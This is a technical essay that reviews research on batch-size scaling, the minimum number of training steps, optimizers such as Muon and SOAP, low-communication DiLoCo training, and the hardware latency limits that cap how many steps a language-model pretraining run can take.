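*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a schedule that goes beyond the OLMo plateau. The mixture-of-experts model has 23.1 billion parameters and uses 3.2 billion of them for each token. Over about 2.07 trillion tokens, the batch grew in six stages from 1 million to 25 million tokens. The last three increases came after 409 billion, 777 billion and 1.375 trillion tokens, so the batch grew considerably faster than the square root of the data. Training remained stable, but without a comparison run we can't tell whether smaller batches would have used the data better.

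The teams disagree about how to set the learning rate when the batch grows. Merrill and colleagues raised it with the square root of the batch size. Tao and colleagues found that this left visible bends in the loss curve and that an exponent of 0.53 worked better. Zhou and colleagues saw no benefit from raising the learning rate.

A schedule that saves data or steps may not save the same share of time. In *LIBRA*, Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model to a fixed loss on 64 GPUs. Starting with small batches cut the data needed by 34%, from 51 billion to 34 billion tokens. But the small batches could not keep all the GPUs busy, so the run finished only 11% sooner. Adjusting how the GPUs divided the work along with the batch size raised the time saved to 36%.

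### Separate terms for batch size and steps

The usual scaling laws predict the loss from the number of parameters and the amount of data, without specifying how a developer divides the data into steps. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, replaces the data term with one term for the batch size and one for the steps:

L = E + a/N^α + b/B^β + c/S^γ

E is the loss that remains with unlimited resources, and a, b, c and the exponents are constants to fit. The last term raises the loss when there are too few steps, however large the batch, and the term before it raises the loss when the batch is too small, however many steps are taken. The law therefore has a best batch size larger than one example, unlike the hyperbola.

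To find that batch size for a fixed amount of data, replace S with D/B. A larger batch then lowers the third term but raises the fourth. The loss is lowest when

B ∝ D^(γ/(β+γ)) and S ∝ D^(β/(β+γ))

The faster the loss falls with extra steps (the larger γ), the fewer additional steps a longer run needs. Schaipp fitted the law to a public collection of about 3,000 training runs and found that the optimal batch size grows as D^0.566, so the number of steps grows as D^0.434. The researchers who had produced the runs fitted the optimal batch size directly and got almost the same exponent, 0.571. Schaipp's method needed only two batch sizes for each combination of model size and data, and therefore only 28% of the runs.

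The law is more reliable for choosing a batch size than for predicting how good a model will be. On this collection, the fitted value of E was about zero, which can't be right because no model can predict human text perfectly. The law also predicted the loss poorly for the smallest and largest amounts of data, and it gave a different optimal model size from a conventional fit.

A separate analysis by Schaipp indicates that batch sizes within a range of roughly a factor of four around the optimum waste no more than 5% of the compute. A developer could therefore choose a batch about twice the optimal size and take about half the steps while wasting little compute.

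*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) gives steps a larger role and calls pre-training "step-limited". It attributes this to the softmax, the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities, which is slow to learn sharply peaked predictions. As a result, the part of the loss that training can remove falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time, so halving it takes about eight times as long. On this view, a larger data set helps mainly because the model trains for longer. That cannot be the whole explanation, because below the critical batch size, larger batches have been shown to reduce the number of steps needed.

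### From batch size to steps

If the critical batch size grows as D^0.47 and a developer keeps the batch at a fixed fraction of it, the number of steps grows as D/D^0.47 = D^0.53. The minimum number of steps grows at the same rate, so buying more chips does not change the exponent.

If a developer has 100 times more compute and keeps to 20 tokens per parameter, the model and the dataset each become 10 times larger, and the number of steps rises by a factor of 10^0.53, or about 3.4. Each step processes three times as many tokens with a model 10 times as large, so it requires about 30 times more arithmetic. Developers can spread most of that arithmetic over additional chips, but the 3.4-fold increase in steps remains.

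The next table compares the published formulas. Its last column extrapolates each one to 15 trillion tokens. The DeepSeek formula comes from a 2024 paper by the company. It originally related batch size to compute, and Schaipp converted it.

| Formula | Growth of batch size | Steps with 100 times the compute | Batch size for 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical, Zhang and colleagues (20% extra data) | D^0.47 | × 3.4 | 36 million |
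| Critical, Bergsma and colleagues (100% extra data) | D^0.462 | × 3.5 | 118 million |
| Optimal, Bergsma and colleagues | D^0.383 | × 4.1 | 7 million |
| Optimal, Schaipp | D^0.566 | × 2.7 | 19 million |
| Optimal, DeepSeek | D^0.688 | × 2.1 | 100 million |
| Constant batch size | D^0 | × 10 | – |

The first two rows are closer than they look, because at the threshold of 100% extra data, the formula of Zhang and colleagues gives 179 million tokens instead of 36 million. The optimal batch sizes differ much more, by a factor of 14. The growth in steps depends less on the choice of formula. All of them imply two to four times as many steps for 100 times the compute, except the constant batch size, which would apply if the OLMo plateau is real. The 2020 analysis implied only 15% more steps.

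The step count grows faster if developers spend their extra compute mainly on data, which they often do because a smaller model is cheaper to use afterward. If the model stays the same size and the data grow 100-fold, the number of steps rises by a factor of 11.5. Developers can instead train a larger model, which reaches a given loss in fewer steps. But each step takes longer unless they can spread the extra arithmetic over more chips. Assuming that time per step grows in proportion to model size, Bergsma and colleagues calculate that small models trained on more than 20 tokens per parameter can reach a target loss fastest. If model size had no effect on time per step, large models trained on little data would be fastest.

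The fitted formulas suggest that the example run could be shortened more than the earlier calculation implied. That calculation assumed that the run's batch size of 16 million tokens was the critical batch size, meaning the one that requires 100% extra data. For the loss that the run reaches, the two formulas instead give critical batch sizes of about 110 million and 170 million tokens. Quadrupling the batch size and the number of chips would then cut the run from 90 days to about 30, rather than 56, and would require 26% to 38% more data. The minimum number of steps would be 80,000 to 120,000 instead of 470,000, so at 8.3 seconds per step the shortest possible run would take 8 to 11 days.

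These figures are long extrapolations. Zhang and colleagues trained on at most about 25 billion tokens, and the example run's 15 trillion is 600 times as much. Bergsma and colleagues compared six or more batch sizes on up to 140 billion tokens, about a hundredth of the example run. If the true exponent is 0.53 instead of 0.46, extending the formula over another factor of 100 makes the result a little over a quarter too low, which is tolerable. A plateau would cause a much larger error. Fits can also depend strongly on which runs they include. When Schaipp left out the runs with the most data for each model size, the exponent of a direct fit for the optimal batch size fell from 0.58 to 0.47.

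### Batch sizes in production

Lyu and colleagues list the batch-size schedules that developers used for three well-known models. Llama 3's batch doubled twice, ending at 16 million tokens. DeepSeek-V3's batch grew from 3,072 to 15,360 sequences over 469 billion tokens of training. The final batch was 63 million tokens if each sequence had 4,096. MiniMax-01's batch doubled three times, from 16 million to 128 million tokens. The first three rows below apply these schedules to the example run's 15 trillion tokens, so that they differ only in batch size. The other rows use each run's own amount of data.

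| Run | Tokens | Batch size (tokens) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 schedule | 15 trillion | 4 → 16 million | 1.1–1.5 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 schedule | 15 trillion | 13 → 63 million | about 250,000 |
| MiniMax-01 schedule | 15 trillion | 16 → 128 million | at least 117,000 |
| OLMo 1B | 4 trillion | 2.1 million | 1.9 million |
| Olmo-core mixture of experts (2026) | 2.07 trillion | 1 → 25 million | at least 170,000 |
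| Instella-MoE (2026) | 7.1 trillion | 16.8 million | 423,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4, larger model (2026) | 33 trillion | up to 94.4 million | at least 350,000 |

Training on the same 15 trillion tokens can take about ten times as many steps under one batch size schedule as under another. Llama 3's final batch size is close to Schaipp's optimum of 19 million tokens, while MiniMax-01's is slightly above the critical batch size of 118 million tokens that Bergsma and colleagues' formula gives. If that formula holds at this scale, MiniMax-01's developers used much more data than a smaller batch size would have needed, in exchange for fewer steps.

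The table shows no sign that runs with more data take more steps. DeepSeek-V4 processed eight times as much text as OLMo 1B and may have needed only a fifth as many steps. This is consistent with the D^0.53 law, which applies when the batch stays at a fixed fraction of the critical size. OLMo 1B's batch was far below the critical size, and developers who start with such small batches can enlarge them faster than the critical size grows. Once their batches approach the critical size, they can no longer do this, and more data requires more steps.

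Most of the recent models in the table are mixtures of experts, but researchers fitted the formulas to models in which every token uses all the parameters. In Tao and colleagues' large run, the router sent each token to 4 of 48 experts, so an average expert saw a twelfth of each batch. Such models might therefore benefit from larger batches, though a related experiment gives reason for caution. If an expert's share of the tokens acted just like a smaller batch, the square-root rule would call for a lower learning rate for the experts. Tao and colleagues tested this reduction on a smaller model that used 4 of 64 experts per token, trying nine learning rates with and without it. The best loss was slightly higher with the reduction (2.878) than without it (2.873). They ran each setting only once and did not measure the critical batch size.

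## Can better methods reduce the number of steps?

The minimum number of steps depends on the optimizer, and most measurements so far come from runs with Adam or its variant AdamW. With an unlimited batch, the gradient contains no noise, and the curvature of the loss becomes the main limit. An update sized for low curvature overshoots where the curvature is high. An optimizer that corrects for curvature can therefore reach the same loss in fewer steps.

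### Why curvature limits progress

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the loss curves 100 times as sharply along one as along the other. Gradient descent uses the same learning rate for both. If the rate is too high, the parameter in the sharp direction overshoots by more each step, so the developer has to use a rate so low that the other parameter moves slowly. At the best rate, each step shrinks both parameters' errors by about 2%. Reducing the errors to a hundredth of their original size takes 230 steps, even with exact gradients. Momentum cuts this to a few dozen. Newton's method, which divides the gradient along each direction by the curvature there, needs only one step.

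Newton's method is impractical for language models, because the Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries. The method also amplifies noise. Where the curvature is small, dividing by it enlarges the random part of the gradient along with the useful part. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* proves that this amplification can change which of two optimizers is better as the batch grows. For any sufficiently large dataset, there is a two-parameter problem on which well-tuned gradient descent beats well-tuned Newton's method with batches of one example, but loses to it when a single batch contains all the data. Correcting for curvature should therefore help most when batches are large.

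Practical optimizers use approximations that need less computation. Most of a transformer's parameters are in weight matrices, and the gradient for each matrix is a matrix G of the same shape. AdamW rescales each entry of G separately. Shampoo also uses the relationships between entries. It keeps running averages L of GGᵀ and R of GᵀG, which record how the rows and the columns vary together, and the update is L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4). SOAP uses the same kind of averages to rotate the gradient into coordinates in which the rows and columns are nearly uncorrelated, applies Adam there and rotates the result back.

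### What Muon does to a gradient

Muon is simpler than Shampoo and SOAP because it doesn't store L or R. It relies on the fact that any matrix M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain perpendicular directions and Σ contains the singular values, which measure how strongly M acts along each pair of directions. The company Essential AI describes the procedure in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025). For each weight matrix, one training step works as follows:

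1. Add the new gradient to a running sum in which older gradients count less and less. The result is the momentum matrix M.
2. Divide M by its overall size, so that no singular value exceeds 1.
3. Repeatedly replace the resulting matrix X with aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, where a, b and c are fixed numbers. This turns each singular value σ into aσ + bσ³ + cσ⁵ and leaves the directions unchanged. With well-chosen numbers, all the singular values soon lie between about 0.7 and 1.3, so X is close to UVᵀ.
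4. Multiply X by 0.2√n, where n is the length of the matrix's longer side. This makes the update about as large as a typical AdamW update, so settings for AdamW also work for Muon.
5. Multiply the update by the learning rate and subtract it from the weights, together with the usual weight decay.

For example, a momentum matrix with rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05) has singular values 10 and 0.1. If the gradient stays the same from step to step, AdamW scales every entry to about 1. The resulting matrix of ones has singular values 2 and 0, so the update doesn't move the weights in the weaker direction. Muon's update has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it moves the weights equally far in both directions.

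Muon doesn't measure curvature, so it helps to the extent that the weak directions of the gradient are flat directions of the loss, where other optimizers make slow progress. The NVIDIA study *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) shows that Shampoo without its running averages gives exactly UVᵀ, so Muon is in effect a simplified Shampoo. Muon needs less memory than AdamW because it keeps one running average instead of two. Its extra arithmetic doesn't depend on the batch size, so it takes up a smaller share of each step's computation as batches grow. Developers still use AdamW for parameters that don't suit Muon, such as the table that converts tokens into vectors.

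### How many steps do these optimizers save?

Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, came closest to measuring the minimum number of steps directly. They trained language models with 150 million parameters, using batches so large that enlarging them further saved almost no steps, and counted the steps needed to reach a loss of 3.25. SOAP took 292 steps and Muon about three times as many. A Gauss-Newton method, which approximates the curvature across all the parameters together, took 54, and a version that ignored interactions between layers took 78. The minimum therefore depends on the optimizer as well as on the model and the data, and existing optimizers need far more steps than the lowest number researchers have reached.

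But a Gauss-Newton step takes far longer than an ordinary one. Abreu and colleagues could not invert the curvature matrix, so they found each update by running Muon on a simplified copy of the model. They split each batch of 240 million tokens into pieces of about 131,000 tokens and ran one inner update on each piece, which makes about 1,800 inner updates per step and 99,000 in total. These inner updates have to run in sequence. Abreu and colleagues point out that the method cannot do better than plain Muon with the same small batches. The experiment therefore saved no time, but it showed how much time developers could save if they found a fast way to compute the same updates.

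Muon itself brings a smaller but immediate gain. Essential AI trained models with 100 million to 4 billion parameters and found that Muon needed 10% to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same loss. At a given batch size, this reduces the number of steps by the same percentage. The example run would then take 77 to 81 days instead of 90, if each step took as long with Muon as with AdamW.

Essential AI also tested batch sizes from 128,000 to 16 million tokens. On the hyperbola, the ratio of the other optimizer's token count to Muon's depends on their minimum data when batches are small and on their minimum steps when batches are large. A constant ratio would mean that Muon reduces both minimums by the same factor and leaves the critical batch size unchanged, while a rising ratio would mean that it reduces the minimum number of steps by more. The ratio generally rose with batch size for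 high target losses, which models reach early in training, and did not fall for lower ones. Muon's advantage therefore persists at large batches, but the evidence that it grows is weakest for the later part of training, which takes the most steps.

Khona and colleagues tested Muon in much longer runs. They trained a Nemotron mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them used for each token, on 3 trillion tokens. The AdamW run used batches of 25 million tokens, and the Muon runs used batches that were the same size, twice as large or three times as large. The last four columns give benchmark scores in percent.

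| Optimizer | Batch (tokens) | Steps | Knowledge (MMLU) | Coding | Math | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 25 million | 119,000 | 73.4 | 62.2 | 79.7 | 81.9 |
| Muon | 25 million | 119,000 | 73.7 | 62.2 | 82.5 | 82.4 |
| Muon | 50 million | at least 60,000 | 74.8 | 63.7 | 81.6 | 82.3 |
| Muon | 75 million | at least 40,000 | 74.0 | 61.9 | 81.5 | 82.6 |

Muon matched AdamW on coding and did slightly better on the other tests, with three times the batch size and little more than a third of the steps. Bergsma and colleagues' formula suggests this is a considerable gain. For the loss that the AdamW run reached, the formula gives a critical batch size of about 46 million tokens, so AdamW should need about 70% more data to reach the same loss with triple the batch size.

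Muon may not be the only reason the runs with larger batches needed fewer steps. Those runs also used batch warmup, starting with small batches and enlarging them in stages. The AdamW run did not, although batch warmup saves steps with AdamW too. The model's mixture-of-experts design may also help, because each expert processes an average of only 3.5 million of the 75 million tokens in a batch.

A larger Nemotron model, with 72 billion parameters, gave mixed results after training on 1 trillion tokens. With twice AdamW's batch size, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW and scored higher on coding (63.5% versus 59.0%) but lower on math (80.8% versus 84.0%).

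Khona and colleagues did not use SOAP for these runs, but they compared it with Muon on another 30-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, at one, two and four times the standard batch size. An improved version of SOAP had a slight edge. The standard version had been unstable with large batches, and training diverged on an 8-billion-parameter model. It recomputed its rotation only about every ten steps and left out the current gradient, so it was correcting for curvature that had already changed. Recomputing the rotation at every step with the current gradient removed the loss spikes.

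Smaller experiments give a different ranking. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* compares five optimizers on a fixed budget of 1.7 billion tokens, with settings tuned separately for each optimizer and batch size. SOAP had the lowest loss with batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens. At 2 million tokens it ranked third, with a loss 0.021 higher than Shampoo's. Muon's loss was lower than Shampoo's at 512,000 tokens and higher at 2 million, each time by less than 0.004. Khona and colleagues did not test Shampoo, and they used a rule to transfer learning rates between optimizers instead of tuning each one fully. Either difference could affect the ranking, so it is unclear which optimizer needs the fewest steps in a large run.

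### A constant factor or slower growth?

An optimizer can reduce the number of steps by the same factor at every scale, or it can make the number grow more slowly as runs get larger. Growth in run size eventually offsets the first kind of reduction. If steps grow as D^0.53, where D is the amount of training data, a developer who cuts steps to a third will need the original number again once the data have grown eightfold.

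The evidence suggests that Muon reduces the number of steps by a constant factor at best. Essential AI found that AdamW needed about 2 billion more tokens than Muon to reach a loss of 3.2, whether the model had 1, 2 or 4 billion parameters. But developers train larger models to lower losses, so this fixed-loss comparison doesn't show how the reduction changes as model and data grow together. The Nemotron runs show a reduction of up to almost a factor of three, but different batch sizes were compared at only one scale.

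In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues trained models of 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, increasing the data along with model size. Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as the models grew. The paper cites a 2025 benchmark by Wen and colleagues that found the same for other optimizers that treat weights as matrices.

Ferbach and colleagues' own optimizer, ADANA, did better. AdamW's running averages always cover roughly the same number of recent steps, while ADANA's cover a longer stretch as training goes on. AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much compute to reach the same loss, and ADANA's advantage persisted or grew with model size. Model size and data grew together in these runs, so about half of the reduction in compute comes from using a smaller model. The other half comes from using less data, which means up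 to about 15% fewer steps because the batch size stayed the same. If the advantage kept growing, the number of steps would grow more slowly. However, the batches contained only about 66,000 tokens, so the result is only weak evidence about the minimum number of steps. Preliminary tests suggest that the gain extends to larger batches if developers adjust ADANA's settings.

### Synchronizing less often

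Ordinary data parallelism combines the gradients from all chips at every step. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) trains several copies of the model, called replicas, on separate groups of chips and combines their results much less often. Each replica takes H ordinary steps, usually with AdamW, on its own share of the data. The system then averages the replicas' changes from the last shared model. It treats this average as a gradient, uses it to update the shared model with momentum (the outer update), and sends the updated model to all replicas as their new starting point.

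If the example run used DiLoCo with four replicas and H = 30, each replica would process 4 million of the 16 million tokens in a step. The replicas would synchronize 31,250 times instead of 937,500, but each would still take 937,500 steps, one after another. The number of steps is D/B, where B counts the tokens that all replicas process in one step, and neither H nor the number of replicas appears in this formula. An up-to-date shared model would be available about every four minutes instead of every 8.3 seconds.

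Synchronizing less often can save time when the network is slow, but it doesn't reduce the number of steps unless the developer also enlarges the total batch. If each of the four replicas processed 16 million tokens per step, the run would take 234,000 steps, the same as ordinary data parallelism with batches of 64 million tokens. DiLoCo would then help only if the larger batch hurt it less than it hurts ordinary data parallelism.

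Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, found that it does. They tuned both methods on models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and used the results to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters. The table gives the best batch size from their separate fits for each method, and the loss the 10-billion-parameter models reached. The third column follows from the fits because, at 20 tokens per parameter, 100 times the compute means 10 times the data.

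| Method | Growth of best batch size with parameters | Steps with 100 times the compute | Best batch size for 10 billion parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | N^0.28 | × 5.2 | 1 (baseline) | 2.090 |
| DiLoCo, 1 replica | N^0.44 | × 3.7 | 2.1 times baseline | 2.086 |
| DiLoCo, 2 replicas | N^0.48 | × 3.3 | 3.2 times baseline | 2.086 |
| DiLoCo, 4 replicas | N^0.51 | × 3.1 | 4.6 times baseline | 2.096 |

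With two replicas, DiLoCo reached a slightly lower loss in about a third of the steps. Using many replicas reduces quality somewhat, though less for larger models. With eight replicas, the loss was 3.9% higher than with data-parallel training for the smallest model and 1.1% higher for the model with 2.4 billion parameters.

DiLoCo works well with larger batches even with a single replica, which has nothing to synchronize with and so saves no communication. Doubling or quadrupling the batch clearly harmed data-parallel training but had little effect on DiLoCo with one replica. The benefit therefore comes at least partly from the outer update with momentum, which makes DiLoCo a different optimizer as well as a different way to divide the work.

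These exponents are the most direct evidence that a method can slow the growth in steps, but the data-parallel baseline weakens this evidence. In the studies discussed earlier, the best batch size for ordinary training grew as D^0.38 to D^0.69. With data proportional to model size, DiLoCo's exponents fall within this range, while the data-parallel exponent of 0.28 is well below it. DiLoCo's apparent advantage in slowing the growth in steps may therefore partly reflect an unusually low estimate for data-parallel training. The fits also describe the best batch size for a fixed amount of data, not the minimum number of steps.

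Developers could go further and train copies of a model separately until the end, then merge them. Four copies training at the same time could each process a quarter of the example run's data in 234,000 steps. But averaging them is not the same as training one model for four times as long, because no copy can build on what the others have learned. In DiLoCo, merging less often usually raised the loss, although the increase was smaller for large models. The average of separately trained copies may even be worse than each copy. If the loss is (w² − 1)², one copy may end at w = 1 and another at w = −1, both with a loss of zero, while their average, w = 0, has a loss of 1. Starting from a shared, partly trained model makes this less likely, but training that model also takes sequential steps. Developers can instead keep the copies as specialists and send each question to the most suitable one.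 This avoids the averaging problem, but each specialist has still learned from only part of the data.

### What theory proves about parallel steps

The theorem by Balkanski and Singer mentioned at the start shows that no algorithm can avoid the long sequence of steps for every convex function by computing many gradients at once. It covers algorithms that can request a huge number of gradients in each round but must choose all the points for that round before receiving any of its gradients.

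Arkadi Nemirovski showed in 1994 how to build a function that makes such parallel requests nearly useless. Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization*, explain the construction. Choose N random, mutually perpendicular directions v₁ to v_N in a space with d dimensions, keep them secret, and define

f(x) = max over i of (vᵢ·x − iγ)

where γ is a small positive number. Finding a low point requires knowing nearly all the directions, because x has to point away from every one of them. The gradient at x reveals only one direction, the one whose term is largest.

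In a space with many dimensions, a point chosen without knowledge of a direction will almost certainly be nearly perpendicular to it. So the products vᵢ·x for all the undiscovered directions are close to zero, and γ is large enough to outweigh the small differences between them. Among the undiscovered directions, the lowest-numbered one therefore always has the largest term. The algorithm discovers at most one new direction per round, however many points it tries, so it needs about N rounds.

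The argument works only up to about d^(1/3) rounds. With more directions, the penalties iγ become so large that they obscure the difference between a good point and a bad one. Balkanski and Singer's bound also relies on this construction. Bubeck and colleagues extended the limit to about √d by adding a second function, a "wall" that hides the secret directions from almost all points except those near the center, which allows a smaller γ. Up to that limit, even a very large number of gradients per round does not significantly improve on ordinary gradient descent. Beyond it, parallel requests do help, and Bubeck and colleagues give an algorithm that uses them. *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (Diakonikolas and Guzmán, 2018) proves similar bounds for other classes of convex functions, including smooth ones.

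For a model with a trillion parameters, √d is a million, which is close to the example run's number of steps only by coincidence. The exact condition in Bubeck and colleagues' theorem contains logarithms and constants, and for a trillion dimensions it covers fewer than 2,000 rounds. The theorem therefore cannot explain why a training run needs hundreds of thousands of steps.

There are also more basic reasons why these results may not describe neural networks. Nemirovski's function is designed to reveal one direction at a time, whereas the gradient of a language model can contain useful information about many directions at once. The theorems also assume that the algorithm has no information about the function except the answers it receives. But developers know their model's structure, and Shampoo, SOAP and Muon already use the fact that its weights form matrices.

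The loss of a neural network is not convex, but this alone does not make parallel training easier, because an algorithm that needed few rounds for all functions would also need few for convex ones, which the theorems rule out. A method designed only for neural networks could still need far fewer rounds than the worst case. Measured plateaus, such as those that Shallue and colleagues and Abreu and colleagues found, are better evidence of a minimum number of steps for real models, but each applies only to the optimizer used in the measurement.

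## How many steps fit into one training run?

The example run fits 937,500 steps of 8.3 seconds into 90 days. A developer who needs more steps can shorten each one or train for longer. However, signals between chips take time, so a step cannot become arbitrarily short. A very long run is wasteful because the developer could have started later with better chips and algorithms.

### The shortest possible step

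*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how long a training step would take with unlimited chips. It treats a language model as a stack of layers, each with two large matrix multiplications. Data must pass through these in order during the forward pass, and gradients must come back through them during the backward pass. Other chips can compute the gradients of the weights at the same time, so each step contains four multiplications per layer that must run one after another.

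No multiplication takes less than a few microseconds. On an A100, a GPU made by NVIDIA, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds even for very small matrices, because the chip needs time to start and finish the operation. Chips that share a multiplication must also exchange their results. A single message over InfiniBand, a fast network common in data centers, takes about 1 microsecond, and combining results from the eight GPUs in a server takes about 10. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 9 microseconds for a multiplication and the communication that follows it. The minimum is then

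shortest step = 4 × layers × latency

For a model with 120 layers, this gives 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or about 4.3 milliseconds. At that speed, 1.8 billion steps would fit into 90 days.

A run that needs more steps than this cannot finish on time, however many chips the developer buys. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this limit the latency wall. To express it as a run size, Epoch AI, the research organization where Erdil worked, assumes that developers train on 20 tokens per parameter. A model with N parameters then needs 20N/B steps, and the run fits into the available time only if

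N ≤ run time × B / (80 × layers × latency)

In three months, with batches of 4 million tokens (the batch size used for GPT-3 and Falcon-180B), the largest model that can be trained has about 370 trillion parameters, which Epoch AI rounds to 400 trillion. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters trained on 20N tokens needs 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations. For the largest model, this is about 2 × 10³¹ floating-point operations (FLOP).

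Cutting latency to a tenth would raise the limit, allowing a model ten times as large and so a run with 100 times as much compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that technology like today's can cut latency further, because it would then be only a few times as long as a single access to a chip's main memory. Epoch AI adds that latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance.

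### How long steps take in practice

The example run's steps are about 1,900 times as long as the minimum of 4.3 milliseconds. Steps in real runs are also much longer than the minimum. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B for around two months on about 16,000 GPUs. Training on 15 trillion tokens with Meta's batch size schedule takes between 1.1 and 1.5 million steps, so an average step lasted roughly 3.5 to 4.7 seconds. The TPU run described in Google DeepMind's textbook would have steps of 1.6 seconds, hundreds of times the minimum.

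Steps take this long because each chip must do a lot of arithmetic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a typical matrix multiplication in the Falcon-180B run occupied a GPU for about 1 millisecond, more than 100 times the minimum time. The run also used pipeline parallelism, so each GPU had to repeat its multiplications for many slices of the batch. They assume 32 slices per step.

A developer could shorten these steps by dividing the work among more chips. But long before a step shrinks to a few milliseconds, the chips spend much of their time moving data instead of calculating.

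### Where extra chips become inefficient

When developers divide a matrix multiplication into smaller pieces, the arithmetic in each piece shrinks faster than the data it needs. Halving all the dimensions of a piece leaves an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data. Below a certain size, the chip finishes calculating before the next data arrive. On an H100 chip, arithmetic and memory access take equally long when the matrices measure about 900 by 900. Communication between servers is slower than memory access, so dividing the work between servers requires larger pieces.

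The formulas in the paper imply that a server with eight H100s works efficiently only if each multiplication lasts at least about 0.1 milliseconds. In the arrangement that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider, each server works on a single layer, and keeping the whole pipeline busy requires splitting the batch into about two slices per layer. Each slice requires six multiplications, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. In every step, a server therefore performs 12 times as many multiplications as the model has layers, one after another. With 100 layers, the shortest efficient step lasts about 0.12 seconds, nearly 30 times as long as the absolute minimum.

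About 62 million such steps fit into three months. With batches of 4 million tokens, that is about 250 trillion tokens, enough to train a model with 12 trillion parameters. The training run would take about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is also the scale at which efficiency starts to fall in Epoch AI's full simulation.

Beyond this limit, training costs more because each chip does less useful work, but adding chips still speeds it up, unlike at the latency wall. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect doubling the number of chips in this range to typically speed up training by 60% to 70%.

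Faster chips do not necessarily raise the efficiency limit, because a chip that calculates faster needs larger pieces of work to stay busy. In the paper's formulas, doubling arithmetic speed alone makes the largest efficient run 16 times smaller. If memory and network bandwidth (the data they move per second) also double, the largest efficient run becomes four times larger instead. From the A100 to the H100, arithmetic speed grew more than bandwidth, so the limit fell from 3 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

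Faster connections between servers help much more. With the fastest network available for H100s in 2024, a copy of the model could spread over enough chips for its weights to fit in their small, very fast on-chip memory. Latency would then be the main obstacle, starting to reduce efficiency at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

### How batch size and depth move the limits

Both limits restrict the number of steps, so a developer can do a bigger training run by processing more data per step. With a batch four times as large, the same number of steps can train a model four times as large on four times as much data, which takes 16 times the compute. Halving the number of layers without changing the number of parameters halves the minimum time per step, which quadruples the compute at both limits.

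Epoch AI's main estimates assume that the batch size grows as N^(1/3) and the number of layers as N^0.27. These two effects nearly cancel, and the latency wall only moves to about 7 × 10³¹ FLOP. If the batch size instead grows roughly as the square root of the data, with the exponent of 0.47 that Zhang and colleagues measured, Epoch AI finds that efficiency starts to fall at around 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP rather than 2 × 10²⁸. This matches the figure for the faster H100 network only by coincidence.

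The same substitution would move the latency wall to a few times 10³⁴ FLOP, which shows how strongly the wall depends on batch growth. This figure is not a usable forecast, because a run of that size would use batches of about 4 billion tokens, far outside the range of Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

Shallower models could also help. If the number of layers stayed roughly the same while batches grew at the expected rate, the latency wall would move by many orders of magnitude, according to Epoch AI. The assumed growth in depth comes from a fit to the models the Chinchilla researchers trained, which gives about 120 layers for a model with 400 billion parameters and 285 for one with 10 trillion. They did not test whether other depths would work better, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little good research on what a developer loses by making a model wider instead of deeper. Epoch AI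 considers faster batch growth the more plausible way past the wall.

The paper makes mostly optimistic simplifications. It ignores the part of a transformer's attention that compares tokens with one another. It also assumes that each token goes to a single expert, that all experts receive the same number of tokens, and that communication takes no longer when more chips take part. Real runs could therefore become inefficient earlier than the formulas predict.

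The assumed batch size of 4 million tokens, by contrast, now looks too small. Llama 3's final batch was four times that size, and DeepSeek-V3's was about 16 times that size. Batches as large as DeepSeek-V3's would raise both limits about 250-fold for a model with 100 layers that uses all its parameters for every token.

However, DeepSeek-V3, like many recent models, is a mixture of experts, and this design lowers the efficiency limit. Each expert receives only part of the batch, which again makes the matrix multiplications smaller. With 16 times as many experts and the same batch size, the largest efficient run has a sixteenth of the compute. A developer would need batches four times as large to make up for this. It is still unclear whether mixtures of experts can use such batches without wasting data.

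Training on more than 20 tokens per parameter also lowers the limits. The number of steps and the batch size determine how much data a run can process, so training on more tokens per parameter requires a smaller model. At 200 tokens per parameter, the latency wall is ten times lower, at about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Hardware has also changed since 2024. NVIDIA now sells systems that connect 72 GPUs with the kind of fast links that used to join only eight. Larger groups of closely connected chips make it easier to divide a multiplication efficiently, but they should help less with the latency wall, because the layers still run in sequence and each exchange between chips still takes microseconds.

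### How close are the largest runs?

When Epoch AI published its analysis in 2024, the largest known training run had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers rarely publish such figures, so estimates for 2026 depend on a few statements and much guesswork.

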